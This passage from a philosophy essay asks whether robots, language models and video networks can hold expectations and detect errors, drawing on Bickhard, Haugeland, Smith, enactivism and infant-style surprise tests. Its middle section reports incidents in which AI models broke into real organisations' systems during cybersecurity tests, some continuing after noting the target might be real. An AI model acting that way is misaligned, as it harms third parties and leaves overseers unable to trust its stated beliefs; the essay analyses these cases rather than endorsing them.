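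This would change if the device had one more rule: if the room is no warmer half an hour after the boiler comes on, turn on an electric heater instead. The device would then have a procedure, an internal state in which the procedure should end, and a mismatch that alters what it does next. If B represents something at the stream, this thermostat seems to represent something too.

Bickhard could accept that. He thinks representation begins in very simple systems, and suggests that a flatworm can have a primitive kind without representing where its sensory inputs come from. But if a £20 heating control can have representations of its own, then having them takes little, and doesn't imply the interest in how things turn out that people usually look for in an expectation.

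It is also unclear when an internal mismatch is an error about the *world*. Suppose the footbridge is still there but one of B's wheel sensors has come loose. B drives over the planks, registers no progress and marks the crossing as blocked. Its internal state is the same as if it had hit the barrier.

If we remove the bridge and the barrier, and B measures its progress only by counting the turns of its front wheels, the wheels roll over the edge of the bank and spin in the air. The count reaches twelve metres and the cell changes to 1, but the robot is still on the wrong side of the stream. For Bickhard, an error in an indication is simply the system's failure to enter the indicated state, so B hasn't made an error yet. That is hard to accept if we wanted B's error to be about the stream.

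Bickhard's best answer here is his point about linked indications. The next procedure, following the lane to number 14, will fail as soon as the camera finds no lane. A loose sensor and a missing bridge would also produce different patterns of failure across the wheels, the camera and a tilt sensor. The more independent checks an agent has, and the better it can use them to tell a fault in itself from a change outside, the more natural it is to say that it has detected an error about the world.

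These checks would still not make the error specifically about a bridge, because CROSS would also have succeeded over a sturdy plank or a frozen stream. Bickhard says the disjunction problem doesn't arise for him, because he doesn't explain content by correspondence, and he counts it as a strength that an interactive representation leaves open exactly what it represents. But this means that B anticipated getting across and didn't expect a bridge in particular to be there.

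### Prediction error in the brain

*Predictive processing*, a theory of the whole brain, relies on the same sort of comparison. Its central claim is that the brain's basic task is to minimise prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory stimulation it predicted and the stimulation it received (Facchin 2021, *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*). An internal *generative model* produces the predictions. In the standard version, some units in a layered network carry predictions and others carry errors, along separate sets of connections. The system can reduce an error by changing its predictions or by acting so that they come true. If a courier steps onto a plank that is lower than it looked, she feels pressure on the sole of her foot slightly later than her brain predicted, and the error helps her to adjust her step.

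Prediction error avoids the sceptic's circle in the same way as Bickhard's anticipations. The brain has both the predicted signal and the received one, so it can compare them without having to compare its model with the plank. But Bickhard thinks representation arises only where a system's outputs affect its later inputs through the environment, and a brain could predict the next image on a screen without doing anything to bring it about.

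Many supporters of predictive processing think that generative models represent things as maps do, by sharing their structure. Facchin discusses Paweł Gładziejewski's influential version of this view, which has four conditions. The model must be similar in structure to what it represents, and must guide action through that similarity. The system must be able to use the model when the thing itself is absent, and to detect errors in the model.

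Version A plausibly meets every condition except error detection. Its map resembles the neighbourhood, apart from one bridge, and A uses the map at the depot to plan a route. Version B also meets the error-detection condition, at least roughly, because it marks the crossing as blocked when it fails to move. On Gładziejewski's approach, the map could therefore be the representation of the stream that B uses and corrects. Bickhard would allow only the indication that CROSS will succeed to play that role.

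Facchin argues that these conditions aren't enough. A *receptor* is a component that responds reliably to some condition, such as the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Many philosophers deny that receptors are representations, because they think a component can react reliably to something without standing for it. But Facchin claims that some receptors meet all four conditions, including error detection. If they do, then either those receptors are representations or the conditions don't distinguish representations from other components.

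He also examines the simplest generative model he knows of, a neural network that controls small robots and lets them move skilfully around their surroundings. He finds no representations in its patterns of activity, its connections or the network as a whole. He concludes that generative models are control structures that embody an agent's skills in perceiving and acting. If he is right, a system can reduce its prediction errors without representing anything that could be false.

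Bickhard objects to researchers who define representation as correspondence, find no correspondence of the right kind in a robot, and conclude that it has no representations. His writings suggest he would reply that they should look for indications of what the robot can do. But it is unclear how much of this disagreement is about the robots, since Facchin and Bickhard could agree on every step by which a robot steers round an obstacle and still disagree about whether to call any of those steps a representation.

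### What a language model can check

Bickhard thought that neural networks failed his test. He argued that a network learns to sort its inputs into classes but doesn't represent anything in particular as their source, so it can't discover that it was wrong about what is there. He was writing mainly about networks that classified patterns. Language models produce text, which can lead to actions, so they need to be assessed separately.

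During pretraining, the training program, rather than the model, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token. Engineers call the mismatch the *training loss*. The process looks like a long series of anticipations being checked against outcomes, but the only effect on the model is that its weights are slightly different on its next run.

One could reply that the model and the training program make up a single system, which detects its own errors. No obvious rule forbids drawing the boundary there, and brains also have separate parts for making predictions and registering errors. But the model's prediction isn't about the result of an action, because the text would have continued in the same way whatever the model had output. Reinforcement learning changes that, because the reward depends on the model's output. In either case, the training program is usually no longer running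 when people use the model, so the model answers questions without the larger system's ability to detect errors.

A model with no tools gets no outside check on a single answer. If version C only outputs a plan to cross the footbridge, it is no better placed than version A to detect an error about the world. Rereading the plan may expose a wrong sum or two conflicting instructions, but this only compares text with text, so it cannot reveal that a crew removed the bridge last night. The sceptic's circle, which Bickhard thinks people escape, fairly describes the model's position.

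Many agents in 2026 are not cut off like this. A coding agent can change a program, run the tests and receive a list of failures. Version C can query its mapping tool and receive an error message. In both cases, the result of the model's output depends on something outside the model and affects what the model outputs next.

Bickhard would also ask whether the agent had indicated the result in advance. If C treats the error message like any other new text, it is closer to the simple thermostat than to the one with the extra rule. An engineer could send C the same message twice, once when its plan relies on the bridge and once when it is only confirming that the bridge is gone, and watch what C does instead of asking what it had expected. If the message disrupts C's plan only in the first case, that would be fairly good evidence of anticipation.

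### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

An agent can receive plenty of feedback and still not correct a false assumption. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models mostly treated the real systems as parts of the exercise, while holding a "false belief about whether the environment was real". One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Another eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

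Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised this explanation. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. Its main evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers showed the results it had received, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled what it received as real in only about 1% of its actions.

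Bickhard's kind of check would have revealed little here, because an action's success doesn't expose a false assumption that the action didn't depend on. B can cross a frozen stream without discovering that the record of a footbridge is false. In a good enough simulation, most of the model's actions would have had the same results as on the real internet. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real, though it wasn't considering a harmful action at any of them.

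But the model also made poor use of the evidence it had. The researchers reran it from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and added clearer signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as without the added signs. In another set of reruns, the results explicitly identified the target as being on the public internet. The model then abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

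## Having something at stake in being right

A person who learned that the computers she had just broken into belonged to a real company, not a training exercise, would probably be appalled. In some of Anthropic's reruns, the model wrote that its target might be real and still acted outside the test environment. Some philosophers think this sort of indifference shows that a system isn't really thinking about the world. On their view, an agent has to register a mismatch and also care that it was wrong.

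### Haugeland on commitment

The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". His book *Having Thought* (1998) explains why caring should matter to thinking about objects. Henry Jackman sets out the argument and criticises it in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*.

Suppose a walker takes an animal across a field for a deer, then gets closer and sees a cow. Haugeland claims that these two sightings don't conflict by themselves, since a deer might have turned into a cow. They conflict only if she holds to a standard that rules this out. Given the standard, her many close-up sightings of a cow can "gang up" on the distant sighting of a deer and show that it was wrong. This is also Haugeland's answer to the disjunction problem. Her first judgement doesn't have to mean "deer or distant cow", because the standard gives her grounds to call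 it a mistake.

The standard has to exclude events that the person applying it could recognise if they happened. A chess player would notice a rook moving diagonally, although the rules make this impossible. Haugeland calls such conceivable but impossible events the *excluded zone*. If the zone were empty, no observation could count against another.

The walker must be committed to the standard, because she could always keep both sightings by dropping it. If she concluded that deer sometimes turn into cows, she would never have to admit a mistake, but she would also lose the distinction between getting an animal right and getting it wrong. So she must refuse to accept apparent impossibilities.

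A courier crosses a footbridge at noon, finds only two bare banks at one, and finds the bridge back in place at two. She should first recheck her observations, since she may have come to a different stretch of the stream. If they were correct, she can revise her standards. Perhaps this bridge slides into the bank to let boats through, and bridges can come and go in a way she hadn't allowed for. If no revision makes sense of what she sees, she has to stop thinking of it as a bridge, as chemists gave up phlogiston.

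Ordinary navigation software can manage the first of these responses. If a satellite reading puts version B two hundred metres from where it was a tenth of a second ago, the program can discard the reading, because delivery robots don't move that fast. But if someone drives the robot across town in a van, a simple program of this kind will keep discarding correct readings. It can't question the speed limit, which the engineers insisted on.

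Jackman objects that Haugeland makes the standards true by definition, since Haugeland says that to repair them is "to change the game itself". Haugeland's view implies that if all cats turned out to be robots, there had never been any cats, whereas Jackman thinks we would have discovered that we were wrong about cats. Similarly, if beliefs had to be rational to count as beliefs, nobody could have inconsistent ones, yet nearly everybody does. These objections seem good. But if the standards can be false like other beliefs, it is harder to say how a commitment to them differs from a very firmly held general belief, and a machine could presumably have a state that works like such a belief.

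### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith took up Haugeland's complaint in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgment*. Lucy Keer quotes his definitions in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). A reckoning system manipulates representations that we can interpret as being about things, but it doesn't understand what they are about and can't hold them to account. A system with judgment takes objects to be objects and knows the difference between appearance and reality. It also *defers* to the world, so when a representation doesn't match the world, it treats the representation as wrong.

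One of Smith's examples is a computer that is told to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person might have missed the swap too, but Smith thinks the computer has no resources for distinguishing a particular stick from "whatever is in the slot". Version B is in the same position if a crew replaces the footbridge overnight with an identical one. A courier might not notice either, but she would understand what had happened if someone told her.

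Smith wants a thinker to question both individual observations and the categories in which it describes the world. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines that his coffee cup seems to leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it, but would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and would look for the mistake. B's program does something similar with the impossible satellite reading. However, it sorts all ground into crossable and blocked. A bridge that can bear the robot but not the robot with a heavy parcel fits neither category well, and judgment would include noticing this.

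Keer finds it hard to tell how much Smith means "judgment" to cover. It includes the basic ability to take an object as an object, but Smith also connects it with wisdom, prudence and even virtue. He says we entrust childcare to adults because a child might follow every instruction and still let a catastrophe happen. Yet that child can expect her mother home at six, so judgment in the full sense can't be necessary for having expectations.

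The narrower ability is a more plausible requirement, but it is hard to test in version C. Today's language models can explain why a replica is not the original bridge and when the difference would matter. Smith could call these explanations reckoning too, because he thinks a system with judgment must be vulnerable to real threats and care about what it is thinking about. He doesn't say in much detail what caring consists of.

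### A standard of one's own

One answer, from biology, is that things can go well or badly for an organism because it has to keep itself in existence. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, starts from a difference between two kinds of stability. An atom stays as it is if nothing disturbs it, but a candle flame goes out if we cut it off from its surroundings. The flame lasts only because its heat melts and vaporises wax and draws in fresh air. Bickhard's account of functions as contributions to keeping a process going depends on this difference.

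A flame can't do anything else when the wax runs out, but a bacterium can adjust to its surroundings. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off again. Bickhard calls this *recursive self-maintenance*, because the bacterium changes what it does to keep maintaining itself. More complex agents also need indications of what they can do next, since an agent can't, for example, get a beer from the fridge in the middle of a forest. It is bad for the agent if these indications are wrong.

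Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use Bickhard's work to argue against machine consciousness, and they extend the argument to understanding and agency. They hold that hunger matters to an animal because of how its own metabolism works, without anyone having to assign it a value. An ordinary "tin-can" robot, as they call it, has no such interest in what happens to it, however good its sensors are. They argue that adding living tissue would not help, and cite a mobile robot, built by Nasuto and colleagues, in which a culture of rat neurons received sensor signals and issued motor commands. The system showed no sign of agency or understanding. This is weak evidence for metabolism in particular, because a small culture of neurons lacks much else that a rat has.

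Bishop and Nasuto also deny that anticipation is enough. Following the biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, they say that an economy or an AI system can anticipate events, but that only an organism makes and repairs its own predictive model. They treat this as all or nothing, and say that Louie proved it mathematically. But a proof about a class of formal systems can't establish that only members of that class have expectations. A courier with a pacemaker also depends on a part that her body neither makes nor repairs, and nobody thinks this makes her expectations less genuine. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that her cells still produce themselves, but they would then have to explain why the cells count and the pacemaker doesn't.

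A more serious problem is that false beliefs can be useful. On Bishop and Nasuto's reading of Bickhard, a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system to maintain itself. Suppose the courier falsely believes that the footbridge is closed and takes the road instead. The footbridge's planks were rotten, so her belief saved her life, but it was still false. Bickhard's own wording in 2016 mostly avoids this problem. On that wording, an indication is false if the interaction it indicates isn't available, and self-maintenance explains why true indications are generally good to have.

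*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that organisms have the goal of staying alive without anyone having given it to them, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. But a goal that comes from outside can still become one's own. A child who learns the violin because her parents insist may grow up to care about it more than they do. Much of what people care about also has little to do with survival. The woman who lays a second plate for her friend cares whether the friend comes, though her life doesn't depend on it.

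The *enactive* tradition, which treats mind as continuous with life, might allow for such cases. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes two conditions for having norms of one's own. The first is *autonomy*, which means that a system consists of processes that keep one another going and would break down without one another. The second is *adaptivity*, which means that the system acts to avoid dangerous conditions before they become fatal. Version B would partly satisfy the second condition if it went back to its charger when the battery ran low. But while a starved bacterium disintegrates, a robot with a flat battery stays intact, and an engineer could recharge it months later.

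Since it has proved difficult to build robots that produce their own bodies, some enactivists propose that a robot's *behaviour* could sustain itself instead, as habits do. Each time someone has coffee on waking, the habit gets stronger, and it might fade if she stopped. If B's habit of crossing the footbridge sustained itself like this, losing the bridge would threaten the habit. B would then have something like a standard of its own without having a metabolism. However, what is good for a habit may be bad for whoever has it, as with smoking, which *The Problem of Meaning* also lists as a habit of this kind. It also isn't clear why a self-sustaining habit would give B any interest in being right.

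### The charge of indifference to truth

Language models face a more specific charge. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made it in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), using the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt thought that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

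1. If a speaker has no concern for whether her words are true, they are bullshit, even if she doesn't mean to mislead anyone.
2. Developers design language models to produce text that resembles human writing, and not to convey truths.
3. So a language model produces its text with no concern for whether it is true.
4. So its outputs are bullshit, including the true ones.

Hicks and colleagues therefore dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements. The word suggests that the model has misperceived something, but the same process produces its true statements too.

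Even if this argument is sound, it gives us a reason to distrust version C's statement that it expected the bridge, but not to deny that it had an expectation. Frankfurt's bullshitter has beliefs but doesn't let them govern what he says. For example, a salesman who will say anything about the weather to sell an umbrella may still expect rain and carry one himself.

The second premise is also less secure than it was for a model with only pretraining. Defenders of representation in language models point out that post-training can select for accurate answers. Hicks and colleagues could respond that a system can become accurate without caring about accuracy.

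That is right, but the way training works doesn't show that a model doesn't care about truth. Natural selection didn't favour truth for its own sake either. It favoured whatever helped our ancestors find food and avoid drowning, and human concern for truth presumably grew out of abilities that did so. If this history doesn't make our concern fake, training wouldn't automatically make a machine's concern fake. We would have to see how the machine behaves when a false answer would be rewarded more than a true one. For example, if the mapping tool reports no crossing but a customer plainly wants to hear that the footbridge is open, does C still report that it is gone?

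Patrick Butlin offers another reply in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents, while supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with correct answers, does not. A supervised network learns to give a better output for each input. A system that learns from rewards can also exploit how its outputs change its later inputs. For example, it might learn to stop and look at the bank now because this makes a successful delivery more likely later. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems which use a model of their surroundings to search through possible actions may even act for reasons.

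If Butlin is correct, such a system has goals, and being right often helps it achieve them. But its goal may not be the one its developers intended. If they reward B for turning its front wheels, B does equally well by spinning them in the air, so it doesn't need to be right about the bridge.

### What it would take for version B to care

A courier who expects a bridge to be standing may care about it only as a way across. If the dispatcher cancels the delivery, she may never think of the bridge again. So it would be unfair to require version B to care about the bridge for its own sake. It would be enough if B had something to lose by being wrong about it.

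One test would be to give B control over the threshold at which its program registers a mismatch. If B only had a drive to reduce registered mismatches, it could raise the threshold until the barrier no longer registered as one. It would leave the threshold alone if it had a stake in getting across, since otherwise it might stay stuck at the barrier. Another test would be whether B makes an extra effort to look at the next bridge before committing a parcel to that route. B as described can neither change the threshold nor choose to check the bridge, because its program fixes both the threshold and the rule for replanning.

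A robot that passed these tests would care about being right at least in the sense that being right served its goals. Haugeland would also want it to insist on standards and repair them when necessary. Bishop and Nasuto would say it still had nothing at stake, because it didn't produce itself. How much that matters depends partly on what kind of concept caring is. Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend little on how a system is built, from "deep" ones, which depend on it more. Caring is shallow if it just means having desires that guide behaviour, in which case a metabolism seems unnecessary, but it is probably deep if it includes being able to suffer.

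Expecting something seems to need only the shallow kind of stake. The reader of the weather page expected rain in Lima with almost nothing at stake. Perhaps a creature with no interests at all couldn't expect anything, but the case for requiring those interests to be metabolic is much weaker.

### When a disappointed expectation matters

Whether a machine could be disappointed in a way that matters morally depends on what makes a life go well or badly. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can be good or bad for them in a way that gives us moral reasons. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a language model with stored records of their observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident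 and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very hard to explain these actions without saying that the agent wanted the party to happen.

According to desire-satisfaction theories, someone's life goes better when she gets what she wants and worse when she doesn't. So if the Smallville agent wanted a party, it would be worse off without one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this could be true even if the agent had no conscious experience. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain affect wellbeing, would say the agent could be worse off only if it could feel them. Some philosophers also think that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to come about. On that view, an agent without consciousness has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have settled the matter, but they think our uncertainty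 should change how we treat such systems.

A desire-based account separates version C's false expectation from any harm to C. If C wants the parcel to reach number 14 and the detour gets it there, C has what it wanted, and the missing bridge did it no harm unless it also wanted to be right. If a thief takes the parcel after C has logged it as delivered, C's desire is frustrated, and most desire-satisfaction theories would count that as bad for C even though C never detects a mismatch.

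This is almost the reverse of what the metabolic account implies. On that account, a dandelion has something at stake because it maintains itself and can die, while C has nothing at stake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that growing is in a sense good for a plant, but they deny that this gives the plant wellbeing. They think an agent rather like C might have wellbeing.

The desire account is difficult to apply to C, however. If C's desire is a sentence in a file, the delivery firm could satisfy it by replacing "get the parcel to number 14" with "wait at the stream". People also sometimes lower their ambitions to avoid disappointment, and we don't always think they are better off for it. But someone who gives up an ambition may still miss it, and it is hard to say what in C would miss the old sentence.

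## Surprise measured in artificial systems

A baby can't say what she expected, so psychologists time how long she looks. In a *violation-of-expectation* experiment, babies watch two similar-looking events, one of which is physically impossible. If they look longer on average at the impossible event, psychologists take this as evidence that it went against something the babies expected. Wynn's experiment with toys behind a screen was one example.

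Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) describe another example in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. An object moves behind a pillar, crosses a gap and moves behind a second pillar. In the impossible event, the object comes out from behind the second pillar without ever appearing in the gap. Infants of two and a half months look longer at the impossible event.

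Babies also look longer at things that are new to them. Experimenters try to control for this by first repeating a display until the baby loses interest, but the impossible event may still differ more from that display than the possible event does. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, tried to separate the effect of novelty from that of violated expectation. Six-month-olds got used to one object and then saw either a new object or a display in which the object had been secretly switched for a different one. Looking time went up in both conditions and did not distinguish them, but the infants did more "social looking", or glancing at another person, after the secret switch.

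So longer looking alone is weak evidence of a violated expectation, and glances at other people may be better evidence. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* raises the possibility that longer looking partly reflects a motive to explore and explain the event. That would be compatible with surprise, since a baby who wants to know where the object went has presumably noticed something odd, but it wouldn't show surprise in Davidson's sense.

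### Three measures for machines

Researchers can't time how long a neural network looks, but they can compute how badly its predictions fitted what came next. The simplest measure is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what then occurred:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, one with a probability of 0.5 has exactly 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.001 has about 10 bits. Katz (2026) applies this measure to language models in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, and notes that he calls a model "surprised" only in the information-theoretic sense.

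Surprisal can be high even when nobody would be surprised. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the result has a surprisal of about 10 bits whichever ticket wins. But nobody expected a different ticket to win, so the result doesn't contradict anyone's expectation.

A second measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares a system's probabilities before and after an observation:

$$D = \sum_i p_{\text{after}}(i)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}(i)}{p_{\text{before}}(i)}.$$

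Suppose a robot's program gives a probability of 0.9 to the footbridge standing and 0.1 to its being gone. The camera then takes a picture with no planks in it. Say that such a picture has a probability of 0.025 if the bridge is standing, since the camera might be pointing the wrong way, and 0.9 if it is gone. The overall probability of the picture was

$$0.9 \times 0.025 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.1125,$$

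which is a surprisal of about 3.2 bits. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is standing drops to 0.0225/0.1125, or 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.97 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose a leaf lands on the lens, an event with probability 0.001 whether or not the bridge is there. The surprisal is about 10 bits, but the robot's probabilities for the bridge stay the same, so the divergence is zero. The divergence therefore seems a better guide than the surprisal to whether an observation upset what the robot took to be true about the bridge.

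The third measure is *prediction error*, which needs no probabilities. A network predicts a list of numbers, and researchers compare it with the list that describes what came next. If the prediction was (0.2, 0.7) and the outcome was (0.5, 0.6), they might add up the differences, 0.3 and 0.1, to get an error of 0.4. This is easy to compute, but a single prediction doesn't indicate how sure the network was. A large error might mean that the network strongly favored the wrong outcome, or only that nothing in the video determined what would come next.

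### The first experiments

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, applied the infant method to neural networks. Before each frame of a video, their network used its memory to compute probabilities for its own internal state, then revised them after receiving the frame. The researchers measured the size of the revision with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they chose because earlier research had found that it predicts how long people look at things.

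The researchers trained the network on simulated videos of ordinary physical events and tested it on 8,000 pairs of possible and impossible videos for each of five principles. In one pair, a plank falls onto a cube and hides it. In the possible version, the cube props the plank up. In the impossible version, the plank ends up flat on the floor, as if the cube had vanished. The training videos included planks that fell flat because nothing was under them, so that the network would not react to the impossible version only because its ending was unfamiliar.

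When the researchers trained a separate network for each principle, the average divergence was higher for the impossible videos for all five. A single network trained on all five showed the effect for every principle except containment, the principle that an object inside a container moves with it.

They also turned the network's predictions back into pictures. In these pictures, part of the cube stuck up above the fallen plank, although the video no longer showed a cube. The pictures are better evidence than the scores because they show what the network predicted, not just that the prediction was wrong.

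For their 2022 study, Piloto and colleagues built PLATO, a network that predicted each object separately. The researchers supplied an outline of each object in every frame, so the network didn't have to find the objects itself. They trained it on simulated videos of moving and colliding objects, none of which included the test events, and measured surprise by the error in its predicted pixels.

The researchers made the impossible videos by cutting and joining possible ones. For example, one video shows a ball rolling behind two pillars, and another shows the same pillars with no ball. The two videos look the same while the ball is hidden, so joining the start of one to the end of the other at that point makes a ball vanish or appear. The possible and impossible sets then contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network therefore can't tell them apart by detecting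 an odd frame or a sudden jump, and has to use what happened earlier in the video.

PLATO had higher error for the impossible videos on all five principles tested. Comparable networks that represented the scene as a whole, without separate objects, did no better than chance.

### Learning from ordinary video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network trained without the simulated scenes and ready-made outlines that PLATO needed. Its developers at Meta trained it on about two million videos, mostly tutorials such as cooking lessons, along with clips of everyday activities and of people handling objects. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. The network also learned how to compute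 these descriptions.

The researchers tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. They gave it the first frames of each video and measured the error between its prediction for the following frames and its description of the actual ones. They counted a pair as correct if the error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects.

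Untrained networks with random weights mostly scored close to 50% on the same tests, but they averaged 58.4% on one GRASP test, about whether objects fall without support. The videos in that test must therefore have contained some clue that a network could use without having learned physics. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98.1% on that test, far more than the clue could explain. But it did not do significantly better than the untrained networks on solidity and collisions.

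*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,416 realistic videos made in a game engine. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either rolls straight on or changes course. Only two of these four videos are physically possible, the one where the ball rolls straight on along the clear path and the one where it changes course at the bricks. In many of the videos the camera moves, and objects stay out of view for longer than in earlier tests.

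| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

V-JEPA 2 is the successor to V-JEPA and was trained on about ten times as many clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model that also takes video, and it had to answer a question about each video in words. These systems are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

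Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is part of the explanation for V-JEPA's low scores, since the model processes only a few seconds of video at a time. If so, the scores don't show that V-JEPA failed to learn that objects persist. A person who has forgotten that a ball went behind a wall won't be surprised when no ball comes out, but she still expects objects in general to go on existing. V-JEPA may instead have learned something that works only in simple scenes. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

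### Where the error occurs

In these tests, researchers average the error over a whole video or take its highest value, so they can't tell whether the error came from the vanished ball or from a cloud behind it. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the frames and the part of the picture where each violation became visible, and computed the error there separately.

They compared four versions of V-JEPA. Two were trained on video from cameras worn on the heads of babies and young children, one using BabyView (about 868 hours) and the other SAYCam (about 472 hours from three children). The other two were the large V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 models that Meta released.

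For an early version of the BabyView model, the whole-picture and local scores led to different verdicts on 28.7% of the 150 pairs. Much of this disagreement may be noise, because this version did no better than guessing. It was right on only 66 pairs by the whole-picture score and 71 by the local score.

The SAYCam model's results are more worrying because its success at judging whether objects follow a continuous path seems to depend little on the place where the physics went wrong. It scored about 80% on that test when Xu and Cai used the whole picture, but about 54% when they counted only the error at the violation. With the same change, the large V-JEPA model's score rose from about 68% to 73%. Local scores also have a weakness, because V-JEPA's description of one part of a picture depends partly on the other parts, so a vanished ball could affect the error elsewhere.

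In one pair from the original IntPhys test, three of the four models had higher error for the possible event than for the impossible one, in exactly the region where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suggest, but haven't tested, that this was because an object moved only in the possible video. The suggestion makes sense, because the position of a moving ball is harder to predict than an empty stretch of floor, even if a ball should have been there.

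### From a score to an expectation

Motion can raise V-JEPA's prediction error even when nothing impossible happens. Garrido and colleagues found that the error jumped when an object entered the scene, because the earlier frames gave no sign of the object. They adjusted their method to filter out such jumps. The jumps are real prediction errors, but it would be odd to say that V-JEPA had expected no object to enter.

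Unusual wording has a similar effect on the surprisal of text. Suppose a language model gives probabilities of 0.3 each to "closed", "shut" and "blocked" as the next word in a report about a bridge. Whichever of these comes next has a surprisal of about 1.7 bits. But all three mean that people couldn't cross, and their total probability is 0.9, which corresponds to only 0.15 bits. Katz calls this problem surface form competition and tries to reduce it by keeping the format of the possible answers consistent.

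An engineer could address much of this in version C by applying the logic of the infant experiments. She could measure the surprisal of the mapping tool's error message twice, once when C's map shows the footbridge and once when it doesn't. If the probability of the message is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the surprisals are about 6.6 bits and 1 bit. The wording is equally odd both times, so the difference of about 5.6 bits must come from the map.

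It is a further step from there to an expectation. *Surprisal theory*, an influential account of how people read, takes a similar step when it claims that the effort of processing a word rises in line with its surprisal. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this claim rules nothing out unless something else determines which probabilities to use. Suppose that a reader has only two possible next words to deal with, and that their difficulties are 1 and 3 on some scale. We can turn these into probabilities by taking

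$$q(\text{word}) = \frac{2^{-\text{difficulty}}}{\text{sum over both words}}.$$

The two powers are 0.5 and 0.125, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their surprisals are about 0.32 and 2.32 bits, which differ by 2, as the difficulties do. If the difficulties had been 3 and 1, we could have found probabilities that fit them just as well.

Researchers have usually avoided this by taking the probabilities from a model that predicts ordinary text well. But Cotterell cites evidence that the best predictor of text isn't the best guide to what readers find difficult. As language models get larger and predict text better, their surprisals at first match reading times more closely, but after a certain point the match gets worse.

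The objection doesn't apply directly to version C, because we can read its probabilities off the model instead of guessing them. But researchers have some freedom in how they test video models. For each physical principle, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score. They report that V-JEPA still performed above chance with a single fixed number, so this choice doesn't account for their result.

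Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, raise a different problem, which does apply to machines. They compared how small language models compute probabilities for the last word of a sentence. Two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, produced very similar final probabilities (correlation 0.92). But the probability of a likely word rose sharply at the last layer in GPT-2, while it built up gradually across layers in Pythia.

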